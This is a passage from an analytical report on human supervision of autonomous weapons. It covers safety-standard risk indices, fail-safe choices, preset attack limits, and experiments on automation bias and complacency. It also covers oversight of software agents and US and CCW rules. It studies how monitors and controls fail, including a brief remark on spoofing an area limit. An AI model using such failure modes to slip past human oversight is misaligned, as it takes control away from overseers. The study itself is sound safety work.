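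| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that an operator or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who does not need to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor provides safety information | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. They may leave out the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no safety work.

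*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference presentation, sets out the steps for using these tables. An analyst starts with a hazard, such as the tower gun firing at a villager. The villager could die, so the accident is catastrophic. Next, the analyst finds the control category. If the gun fires half a second after it detects a figure, nobody can intervene in time, so the targeting software belongs in category 1 and gets index 1. Its developers must then do all four kinds of analysis and the in-depth tests.

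If the gun waits ten seconds and a soldier can stop it, its software arguably moves to category 2, which the standard calls "semi-autonomous" even though the gun is still an autonomous weapon. But the index stays at 1 because someone could die, so the developers still have to do all the same work. Giving a supervisor time to intervene would make a difference for less dangerous equipment. Suppose the tower had a siren instead of a gun, loud enough to permanently damage an intruder's hearing but not to kill anyone. Its software would get index 2 if someone could stop the siren in time, and index 1 if nobody could.

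To reach index 2 with a lethal gun, the designers would have to move it to category 3, where a soldier completes each attack and each hazardous condition has independent safeguards. A soldier who saw only the picture from the gun's own camera probably wouldn't count as an independent safeguard.

Supervision depends on the soldier's screen, so the software that runs it needs the same attention. If the soldier must act immediately on what the screen shows, and a frozen or delayed picture could let the gun kill someone, the display software also belongs in category 2 and gets index 1.

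The standard does not forbid a weapon whose developers have skipped this work. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the software's contribution to the risk counts as "high". The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk. A representative of the users has to agree before anyone accepts it, and there is at least a record of who did.

The standard also ranks safety measures by how well they work. The best is to choose a design that removes the hazard. The next best are, in order, changing the design to make accidents rarer or milder, adding devices that interrupt an accident, and warning people. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone when an accident could kill or seriously injure someone. The Department of Defense doesn't say where a human supervisor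 belongs in this ranking. An alarm that prompts the soldier to look at the screen is a warning, and an order to watch the screen all night is a procedure, so most of what the soldier contributes would fall in the bottom two groups. A device that cuts the power after two attacks ranks above both because it interrupts the accident.

### Jammed links

If a drone stops attacking when it loses its link, an enemy who knows this can easily disarm it by cutting the link. Commanders may therefore prefer a "fail-deadly" drone, which keeps attacking new targets without the link, just when enemy action has made mistakes more likely. Work wrote that a data link could have solved the problem with LOCAAS but would have added cost and introduced new vulnerabilities.

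Some weapons lack a reliable communication link even without jamming. Defense One (2015) cites the undersea environment as an example of where communication is intrinsically difficult. Supervising the CAPTOR continuously would have been hard even in peacetime.

One reply is that preset limits still work when the supervisor can't be reached. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that armed forces should think less about controlling autonomous systems and more about commanding them. Under "mission command", which many Western armed forces practise, a commander gives subordinates a purpose and constraints, then lets them decide how to carry out the task. This suits robots whose communications have low bandwidth, long delays and unsteady signals.

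Mission command suits autonomous weapons only in part. A lieutenant with orders to attack vehicles on the northern road would understand that the purpose was to stop enemy soldiers, and would hold fire on seeing a line of buses. A drone with the same orders would not understand their purpose. Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command depends on the context. The constraints for a drone therefore have to be tighter than those for a lieutenant, because nobody can expect the drone to recognise when they no longer make sense.

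A drone could also have stricter limits when it loses the link to its operator. Suppose 100 drones share a flaw, each carries four missiles, and the enemy jams all of them at once. If they may use all their missiles, they could make 400 wrong attacks. If each may attack once more within five minutes and must then go home, they could make 100. If they must stop immediately, they could make none, but the enemy's tanks would get through. The right choice depends on how much the army needs to stop the tanks and how many civilians live in the area.

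### Attacks faster than a person can react

Work's best example against compulsory live supervision is the CBU-105 bomb. An aircraft drops it towards a group of armoured vehicles, and it releases 40 small munitions called skeets, each of which finds and attacks a vehicle within seconds. He argues that supervising them would take one operator per skeet, and that commanders might use unguided bombs instead, which could kill more civilians.

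The stopping-time formula supports him. If the skeets make 40 attacks in five seconds, they attack eight times a second, so a stopping time of 25 seconds would allow 200 attacks (8 × 25). But there are only 40 skeets, so *N* is 40 with or without the supervisor. In general, a supervisor reduces the number of wrong attacks only if they can stop the weapon before it uses up its permitted attacks.

But the CBU-105 also shows how a failure can be limited. A person chose the group of vehicles shortly before the attack, the skeets cover a small area, and the bomb can make at most 40 attacks. Because a person chose the group, Work doesn't count the bomb as autonomous. His argument is much weaker for a drone that searches a valley for several hours, because someone usually has time to look at a picture before each attack.

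Speed can also be a reason to involve people earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* points out that weapons could attack their own side faster than people could intervene, which gives armed forces a reason to keep people in the chain of decisions as a fail-safe. Someone who can only stop the weapon would then be too late, but a weapon that needs approval for each attack has to wait. This delay makes the weapon too slow for some defences.

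### When stopping is dangerous

A missile flying towards a warship at 300 metres a second will arrive 20 seconds after the ship's radar detects it 6 kilometres away. A supervisor who needs 25 seconds to respond is too slow to stop a wrong attack or approve a right one. This is why navies let guns such as the Phalanx, which shoots down missiles close to a ship, fire automatically.

Holding fire isn't necessarily safer for such a gun. Suppose the computer has found a fault in its own classifier, and an unidentified object is approaching a ship with 200 sailors on board. The object is either a missile that would kill all of them or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. If *p* is the chance that it is a missile, an average of 200*p* people die if the gun holds fire, and 2(1 − *p*) die if it fires. Firing therefore kills fewer people on average when *p* is above about 1 per cent. If the aircraft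 would instead be an airliner with 290 people on board, *p* has to be above about 59 per cent.

No single fail-safe state suits every ship in every sea, so it is better to let the commander choose one beforehand, based on which aircraft are expected nearby. Patriot and Aegis can also return quickly to human control, which according to CNAS is especially important when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. A supervisor may do more good by changing the mode an hour before an attack than by pressing a stop button during it.

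Some preset limits still work in these defences. A gun can be set not to fire at anything slower than a certain speed, which protects airliners but lets slow missiles and drones through. It can also be set not to fire into part of the sky that friendly aircraft use, although an enemy who discovers the gap may send missiles through it. A limit on the number of attacks is the most dangerous. If 30 missiles are coming and the gun has to stop after ten attacks until the sailors authorise more, a missile may hit the ship before they can do so.

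### When the fault is in the limits

Preset limits answer many of the objections to live supervision, but a machine has to enforce them, and that machine can fail too. The tower gun with the reversed sign still applied its fence rule, but to the wrong side. A drone's area limit depends on an accurate position reading, so an enemy who feeds the drone false satellite signals can lead it out of the permitted area without triggering the limit.

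The other limits have similar weaknesses. A limit on running time needs an accurate clock, which the Patriot battery at Dhahran lacked. If the tower gun stores its count of attacks in ordinary computer memory, a power cut may reset the count to zero, allowing two more attacks after every restart. If all the limits run on the same computer as the classifier, a single crash could disable them all.

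The supervisor can catch some of these errors, for instance by noticing on a separate map that the drone has left its area. But if the enemy is also jamming the link to the drone, one attack can defeat both the area limit and the supervisor.

Engineers can reduce the problem by enforcing the limits with simple parts separate from the targeting software. A steel block on the tower can stop the barrel from turning towards the base, whatever the target coordinates are. A mechanical timer can cut the power at four in the morning. A gun with only enough ammunition for two bursts can't fire a third, but somebody has to climb the tower and reload it during a real attack on the base.

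## How often do human supervisors catch a failure?

A supervisor with enough time to stop a weapon still has to notice that something is wrong. In experiments, people who monitor machines often miss failures, and often defer to the machine when they disagree with it. The rates vary so much with the task that no single figure applies to the crews of autonomous weapons, but the experiments show some of the conditions in which a supervisor is likely to fail.

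### Watching a screen where little happens

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied how people run automated industrial plants. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The soldier who watches the tower gun's screen from eight in the evening until four in the morning would pass that limit at about half past eight. To stay within it, the army would have to divide those eight hours into sixteen half-hour shifts.

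The obvious fixes don't work very well. Managers can make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when it stops working, and it goes off only for problems that its designers thought of. If the tower gun's computer could recognise that the figures at the fence were villagers fleeing a fire, it could hold its fire without alerting a supervisor.

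Bainbridge thought the monitor's task was partly impossible. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. Nobody can follow the computer's calculations as it makes them, so the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This is less of a problem for the tower gun, because a soldier can see that it is pointing at a child without following any calculations. A Patriot crew sees only a symbol and some numbers, so it has much less information for judging the result.

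People who do notice a problem may need time to understand it. Bainbridge wrote that operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while someone who has only been monitoring has to act quickly on very little information. Skills also fade without practice, so an experienced pilot who has spent years watching a drone fly itself may handle it like a beginner. This matters little if the supervisor only has to press a stop button, but it matters more on a warship under attack, where somebody has to take over the defence after switching off the computer. According to a NASA presentation, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

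### Giving way to the machine

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of two problems in how people supervise machines. Complacency means that people stop checking a machine properly. Automation bias can lead them to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow its bad advice. People became complacent when other tasks competed with the machine for their attention, and simple practice did not cure this. Both problems affected experts as well as beginners. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

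*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a machine could change people's minds about an attack. In the first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, though the participants did not know its opinions were random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

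Participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. According to UC Merced's *Study*, a summary from the university where most of the researchers worked, participants had first seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In interviews and surveys afterwards, they indicated that they had taken the decisions seriously.

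Participants were less likely to change their minds if they had first answered "civilians" than if they had first answered "enemies". This is mildly encouraging for supervision, because a stop button is most useful when the supervisor sees civilians and the machine has classified them as enemies.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including South Korea. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, with some or all of its features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

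Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure may not be directly comparable with the 58 per cent in the drone simulation, because it appears to include rounds in which the adviser agreed and participants had no reason to change. If the adviser disagreed half the time, participants may have changed their answers in as many as 46 per cent of disagreements (0.23 ÷ 0.5). Some of those changes were improvements, because the adviser was sometimes right.

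When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, participants changed their answers more often for a human than for an algorithm. When they described it as still in training, participants were more willing to follow the algorithm. A soldier who gets a second opinion from a confident colleague may therefore find the colleague as hard to contradict as the computer.

### Civilians, cadets and trained crews

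Trained crews may change their answers on an algorithm's advice less often than the members of the public Horowitz and Kahn tested. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of 5 practice aircraft correctly (53 per cent), although they had no time limit and could see the whole aircraft. A trained operator should do much better. Participants who got all five right changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently, but these results give some reason to doubt that.

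For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets showed less automation bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm. The researchers thought military education might explain this, but said they could not prove it.

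There are other possible explanations. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test almost two years after Horowitz and Kahn published the public's results, and many people became more familiar with AI in that time. The comparison doesn't contradict Parasuraman and Manzey, because people can be less prone to a bias without being free of it.

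None of these tests resembled a quiet night at the tower gun. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish, well within Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention. The machine was also often wrong, whereas a good weapon might make one serious mistake in a year. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Trained crews are probably better than civilians at recognising aircraft, but they may check a weapon less carefully the more reliable it is.

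Soldiers also have habits and orders that civilians lack. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted the system partly because the Army had taught them to, so military training can either raise or lower the chance that a supervisor catches a failure.

Much of the newest research is about software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), recent studies found that people and agents together did better than agents alone, which counts against removing the supervisor. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who review only an agent's output do not reliably catch its errors, and that they need to follow its work as it happens.

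A machine's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, the first needed human review in 39.2 per cent of cases and the second in 29.6 per cent. Perhaps the second was better at flagging uncertain cases.

These results may not carry over to weapons, because an attack can't be undone, whereas a programmer can usually test code again before anyone relies on it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that even for ordinary software, most experiments have used artificial checking tasks, so researchers know little about how people supervise machines in their daily work.

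### When a supervisor does more harm than good

If supervisors miss many failures and make mistakes of their own, having no supervisor may sometimes be safer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, support human oversight but warn that it can introduce new errors and can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe.

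A simple model shows when it does. Let *p* be the chance that the weapon makes a harmful mistake in one encounter, and *d* the share of those mistakes that the supervisor catches. Let *q* be the chance that the supervisor adds a harmful mistake, for example by stopping a gun that is firing at a real missile. Without a supervisor, the chance of harm is *p*. With one, it is

*p*(1 − *d*) + *q*

The supervisor therefore helps only when *pd* is greater than *q*.

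Suppose the tower gun makes a harmful mistake in 1 per cent of encounters (*p* = 0.01), the soldier catches 60 per cent of these (*d* = 0.6), and the soldier adds a mistake in 0.2 per cent of encounters (*q* = 0.002). In 10,000 encounters, the gun alone would make 100 mistakes. The soldier would catch 60 of these, leaving 40, and add 20, for a total of 60. Supervision would cut the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

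Now suppose engineers improve the gun until it makes a mistake in only 0.1 per cent of encounters (*p* = 0.001). The soldier rarely sees it fail, grows less attentive and catches only 20 per cent of its mistakes (*d* = 0.2), but still adds mistakes at the old rate. In 10,000 encounters, the gun alone would make 10 mistakes. The soldier catches 2, misses 8 and adds 20, for a total of 28, so supervision raises the chance of harm from 0.1 per cent to 0.28 per cent.

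All these figures are invented, but the drone simulation allows a rough estimate from real people. The percentages that Holbrook and colleagues published imply that participants corrected about 34 per cent of the robot's wrong answers and spoiled about 9 per cent of its right ones. Their final answers would have been right about 63 per cent of the time across all rounds, which is better than the robot alone (50 per cent) but worse than the participants without it (72 per cent).

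If the robot had been right 99 times in 100 and people had treated it the same way, they would have added about 25 errors for every one they corrected. This probably exaggerates the danger for real weapons, because the task was deliberately hard and people would overrule a machine less often if they could see that it was nearly always right. They would then add fewer errors, but would probably also correct fewer.

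The argument for removing the supervisor is sound in cases like the second one, but using it requires knowing which case applies. The argument also explains why the same supervisor may help with a mediocre weapon but do harm with an excellent one.

### Unknown failure rates and rare disasters

An army seldom knows *p* before a war, because trials may not resemble combat. The M85 bomblets failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as their manufacturer had claimed. If the improved tower gun also failed ten times as often in combat as in trials, its failure rate would be 1 per cent again. A soldier who still caught only 20 per cent of its mistakes would catch 20 in 10,000 encounters and add 20 new ones, so supervision would do no net harm. The soldier would probably also become more alert after seeing the gun fail. Supervision is therefore a form of insurance against a weapon that fails more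 often than its tests suggested.

Opponents of supervision can correctly reply that *d* and *q* are just as uncertain, but that uncertainty makes it hard to be confident that removing the supervisor would reduce harm.

Some mistakes are also worse than others. In the second case, the soldier adds ten mistakes for each one caught (20 ÷ 2). Supervision is still worthwhile if the average mistake caught would have been more than ten times as bad as the average mistake added. That is plausible on a quiet border, where wrongly holding fire may let a smuggler through but wrongly firing may kill a family. On a warship under missile attack, wrongly holding fire can be the worse mistake.

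Rare mass failures can change the result even more. Suppose 9 of the improved gun's 10 mistakes each kill one person, and the tenth is a software fault that keeps the gun firing until it has killed 50. Without a supervisor, 59 people die. With one, the soldier catches one of the small mistakes and stops the runaway gun after three deaths, so 11 people die. Supervision would do more harm than good only if the soldier's own 20 mistakes killed more than 48 people.

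However, this reply is weaker if the gun has good preset limits. If it may attack only twice, with one death per attack, the software fault kills 2 people instead of 50, and the total without a supervisor is 11. A soldier who catches the same two mistakes, but too late to stop the gun's second shot, reduces the total to 10. The 20 added mistakes could easily outweigh the one life saved. As long as the limits hold, they prevent many of the deaths that would otherwise justify a live supervisor. But if the gun's counter resets after a power cut, the soldier is again the only protection against a massacre.

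The model also leaves out some of what people can do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises engineers for treating variation in how people work only as a liability, and argues that human adaptability is an indispensable asset. For example, a soldier who doesn't understand why people are running towards the fence can telephone the village or switch on a floodlight.

An army that takes the soldier away from the screen can still have people supervise its weapons. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time supervision from longer-term supervision, in which people study many results together and redesign the system or its use. An analyst with the records of 200 tower guns might notice that they all mistake farmers carrying tools for intruders, an error too rare to stand out at any one tower. This would come too late to save the first farmer, but it may prevent many later deaths without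 the risk of a supervisor adding a mistake during an attack.

Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant at all. By the same reasoning, evidence that a supervisor cannot control a weapon isn't by itself a reason to let it run unsupervised, because the safest choice may be not to use the weapon.

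### How to make supervisors better

Good but indirect evidence supports giving each person fewer weapons to supervise. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people became complacent when tasks competed for their attention. If a soldier watches 40 guns and each shows a figure every ten minutes, the soldier gets a new picture every 15 seconds on average. With four guns, the soldier gets one every two and a half minutes, which leaves time to look properly. But a soldier with a single gun on a quiet border may see nothing for weeks and become bored. None of these studies shows how many weapons one person can safely supervise.

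Short shifts would help with boredom, and so might handing the work back to the person now and then. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model that reproduces several well-established findings, including that periodically returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. Bainbridge had also suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. The army could run the tower gun for an hour each night in the mode that requires the soldier to approve each attack. The soldier would practise judging the pictures, and the gun could not fire by itself during that hour.

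Inserting test faults is more controversial. For example, the army might occasionally show the soldier a recorded picture in which the computer has labelled a child as an intruder. Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. But the review that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people check a machine more carefully when its accuracy varies.

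If the screen shows right after a staged picture that it was a test, the soldier need not be misled for long and can keep a fair idea of how often the real gun fails. The soldier might mistake a real failure for another test and hesitate, so the rule has to be to stop the gun first every time. The gun must also be unable to act on the staged picture.

The best argument for test faults may be that they measure *d*. If soldiers stop 60 of 100 staged mistakes, the army can estimate that they catch between about 50 and 70 per cent of mistakes of that kind. Staged attacks by real intruders would give an estimate of *q*. Both estimates would be too optimistic if the army then stopped the tests, because the tests themselves may keep the soldiers alert.

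Displays that show the computer's uncertainty are promising, but the evidence is mixed. The NASA presentation proposed more transparent automation to help people respond to failures without losing automation's benefits. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants a simple version of this, a description of how much testing the adviser had had. Participants with perfect practice scores followed a well-tested algorithm about 20 per cent of the time and one still in training 16 per cent. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong most needed this information but seem to have used it least, since they followed both algorithms at about the same rate.

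A classifier can also report high confidence when it is wrong. If it has learned to mistake muddy tractors for tanks, the screen may show "tank, 99 per cent" above a picture of a tractor. The percentage would make the soldier less likely to question the label. Displaying the computer's uncertainty helps in fog, when the computer has some sign that its picture is poor, but it helps much less with a flaw that the computer cannot detect.

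The evidence is most contradictory on whether training can teach people to doubt the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training could not prevent automation bias, whereas the West Point results suggest that education may reduce it. In the nine-country experiment, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after an algorithm's advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short course that taught soldiers just enough to feel familiar with the technology might therefore make them trust it more.

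Knowing more about AI may also help people choose when to defer to it. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew a lot. This is a correlation, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. Still, teaching soldiers when to defer is a better aim for training than teaching doubt alone, because a soldier who doubts everything will catch more of the gun's mistakes but will also stop more justified attacks, so both *d* and *q* will rise.

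Bainbridge recommended using simulators to practise for rare events, with an emphasis on general strategies, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She also suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice on the job. An army that buys very reliable automated guns to reduce its number of soldiers may therefore have to spend part of the savings on training those who remain.

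## What do national and international rules require?

No treaty requires an army to keep a soldier at the tower gun's screen, and neither does the best-known national policy, the American directive on autonomous weapons. The directive sets conditions for how the Pentagon designs, tests and approves these weapons. The parties to the CCW have agreed on a list of measures, but the list isn't binding, and in November 2026 they postponed deciding whether its successor will be.

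### What the American directive asks for

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), applies to every part of the department. It was still the latest version when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the policy in March 2026.

The directive's central requirement is that designers allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can come long before the attack, so the requirement does not necessarily demand a supervisor. A commander who chooses where to put the tower gun, what it may fire at and when to switch it on has already exercised some judgement over its use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", so how much judgement is enough can differ from one weapon to the next.

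The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. For the tower gun, that could mean a red team that feeds it false signals. But the directive sets no pass mark, so testers who ran 299 trials and testers who ran 2,995 could both claim to have tested realistically. The CCW's rules on mines, by contrast, set a numerical maximum failure rate.

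After engineers change a weapon's software, testers must check that its safety features still work, which is called regression testing. A weapon that changes its own behaviour by learning must also be retested. Regression testing could well have caught the reversed sign in the tower gun's coordinates if an update introduced the error and the tests included a target on the base's side of the fence.

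The clause that limits the time and area of an attack comes closest to bounded supervision, but it doesn't limit the number of attacks, which was the limit that helped most when fifty tower guns failed together. Another clause calls for weapons robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. "Minimise" is open to interpretation, because engineers can nearly always make a failure a little rarer by spending more money.

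Finally, trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. The tower gun therefore needs a working stop button and a screen that operators can understand, but the directive doesn't require anyone to be at the controls.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon formally develops it, and again before the Pentagon fields it. They include the head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, whether the design and the test plan meet the conditions above. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive allows a weapon that passes the review to attack without a supervisor.

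Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review because a person selects their targets. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and those that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The tower gun targets people, so it would need approval even with a soldier at the screen. A supervised Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably be exempt, because the exemption treats aircraft as objects even when they have people aboard. This is awkward, because Patriots killed three airmen by mistake in 2003, including the two men in the Tornado.

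There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Bases need missile defences, these systems have long been in service, and they still have to meet the directive's conditions on testing and design. Senior officials in Washington would also probably not have discovered that one battery in Kuwait lacked the codes for an IFF mode. But they might have asked why nobody had fixed the problem after tests showed that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

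### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the memorandum also orders a review every year, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Yearly reviews could bring in better test methods sooner. But a weapon whose trials take two years might have to meet three versions of the rules, or the rules could be loosened before anyone has seen how the last version worked.

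A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns about its stated aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He thought a rushed revision could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. He also suggested that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an accident, so that the host country would restrict or withdraw American access to its bases. The possibility of losing that access gives the Pentagon a self-interested reason to test thoroughly, even if it discounts the risk to foreign civilians.

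Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff who worked specifically on civilian harm. The letter doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to weaken any particular safeguard. But according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an earlier order requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models implied that the Pentagon would reassess its previous restraints.

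Outside experts disagreed about how much to change the directive. A July analysis in Just Security argued that it needed tighter definitions but not an overhaul. CSIS wanted the Pentagon to go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system. For the tower gun, this would settle whether the camera on the next tower is part of the weapon. Reviewers would have more to examine, but they would be more likely to find a fault in the connection between the camera and the gun.

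A separate Pentagon memo is meant to speed up approvals for weapons against drones. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a repost of the department's announcement, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and should generally finish legal reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. If an official doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office. Any official who refuses a request must record the reasons and submit them to a joint task force. The announcement mentions no such duty for approvals, so a nervous official may find it easier to approve a request than to refuse it.

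The memo also tells the armed forces not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change creates a new risk". This avoids unnecessary work when two bases are alike. But suppose the Army approves a gun against drones at a desert base and then moves it to a base beside a flying club. The gun hasn't changed, and its use is still "defend a base against drones", so a new review depends on somebody recognising that the light aircraft next door are a material change. The M85 bomblets had also done well in trials whose conditions differed from those in combat.

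The department said the memo did not change its rules on when troops may use these weapons and did not authorise compromises to safety. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued a corrected version by 10 November.

### The text that governments agreed in Geneva

The CCW's expert group worked on its text for 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the group had adopted it by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. Both dates make sense because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a custom that lets diplomats talk past midnight while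 the meeting officially remains on its last day.

According to the chair, the adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and it specifies how people are to exercise them. It restates that this law applies and sets out related prohibitions. It also contains measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

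The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood in December, shows in more detail what the group had in mind. The group changed the wording up to the last night, so the draft is a guide to what governments discussed and not to exactly what they adopted. It called on states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through several measures:

- Commanders would restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself.
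- The weapon could not significantly change the parameters of its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during use.
- It would operate only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.
- Operators could deactivate it in time, "and/or" it would contain a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

These measures are close to bounded supervision, and they include a limit on the number of attacks, which the American directive lacks. However, the "and/or" allows a weapon to comply without a supervisor. A drone that nobody can contact would satisfy the last measure if it switched itself off after four hours, although it could attack a line of buses before then. The measure is still useful because it stops an abandoned drone from killing someone a week later.

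The draft called for evaluations with realistic simulations of the weapon's use. During the final session, some states preferred the word "realistic", while the ICRC suggested that tests should be representative and Mexico said it could accept either, according to a United Nations transcript. The choice matters because a simulation of one burning village can be realistic without showing how often villages burn, and testers need a representative set of conditions to estimate how often the weapon will fail.

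The draft also asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The review would assess whether the weapon still complied with IHL, but the draft did not ask for new trials, so a lawyer could conclude that a retrained classifier remains lawful without anyone testing it again. The American directive is stricter on this point because it requires new tests.

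### What the negotiators removed

The text lost much of its content in the last few days. On 3 September the chair presented a revised version and explained his changes, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. In the December draft, states were to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair said some governments would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. He left the matter to possible future negotiations.

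He also softened a duty to understand the weapon. States would no longer have to ensure that people understood it, only that it "can be understood". His reason was that understanding is difficult to guarantee, and he is right that nobody can guarantee it. But the Patriot's limitations could be understood in 2003, since testers had already found them. The operators' training still didn't cover them.

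Further cuts followed that night and the next. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text has no references to design and development or to ethical considerations, and covers only IHL instead of all international law. The words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" are gone too. None of the four was in the December draft, so states had added them during 2026 and then removed them. On 3 September Armenia had still welcomed the text's safeguards on reliability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, as calling the text "substantially diluted in the last hours".

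Removing design and development from the text probably matters more for malfunctions than removing the word "reliability", because many of the limits that contain a failure have to be part of the design. On this reading, the text doesn't apply until the tower gun has been built, and an officer in the field can't then add a counter that survives a power cut or a stop button that bypasses the computer.

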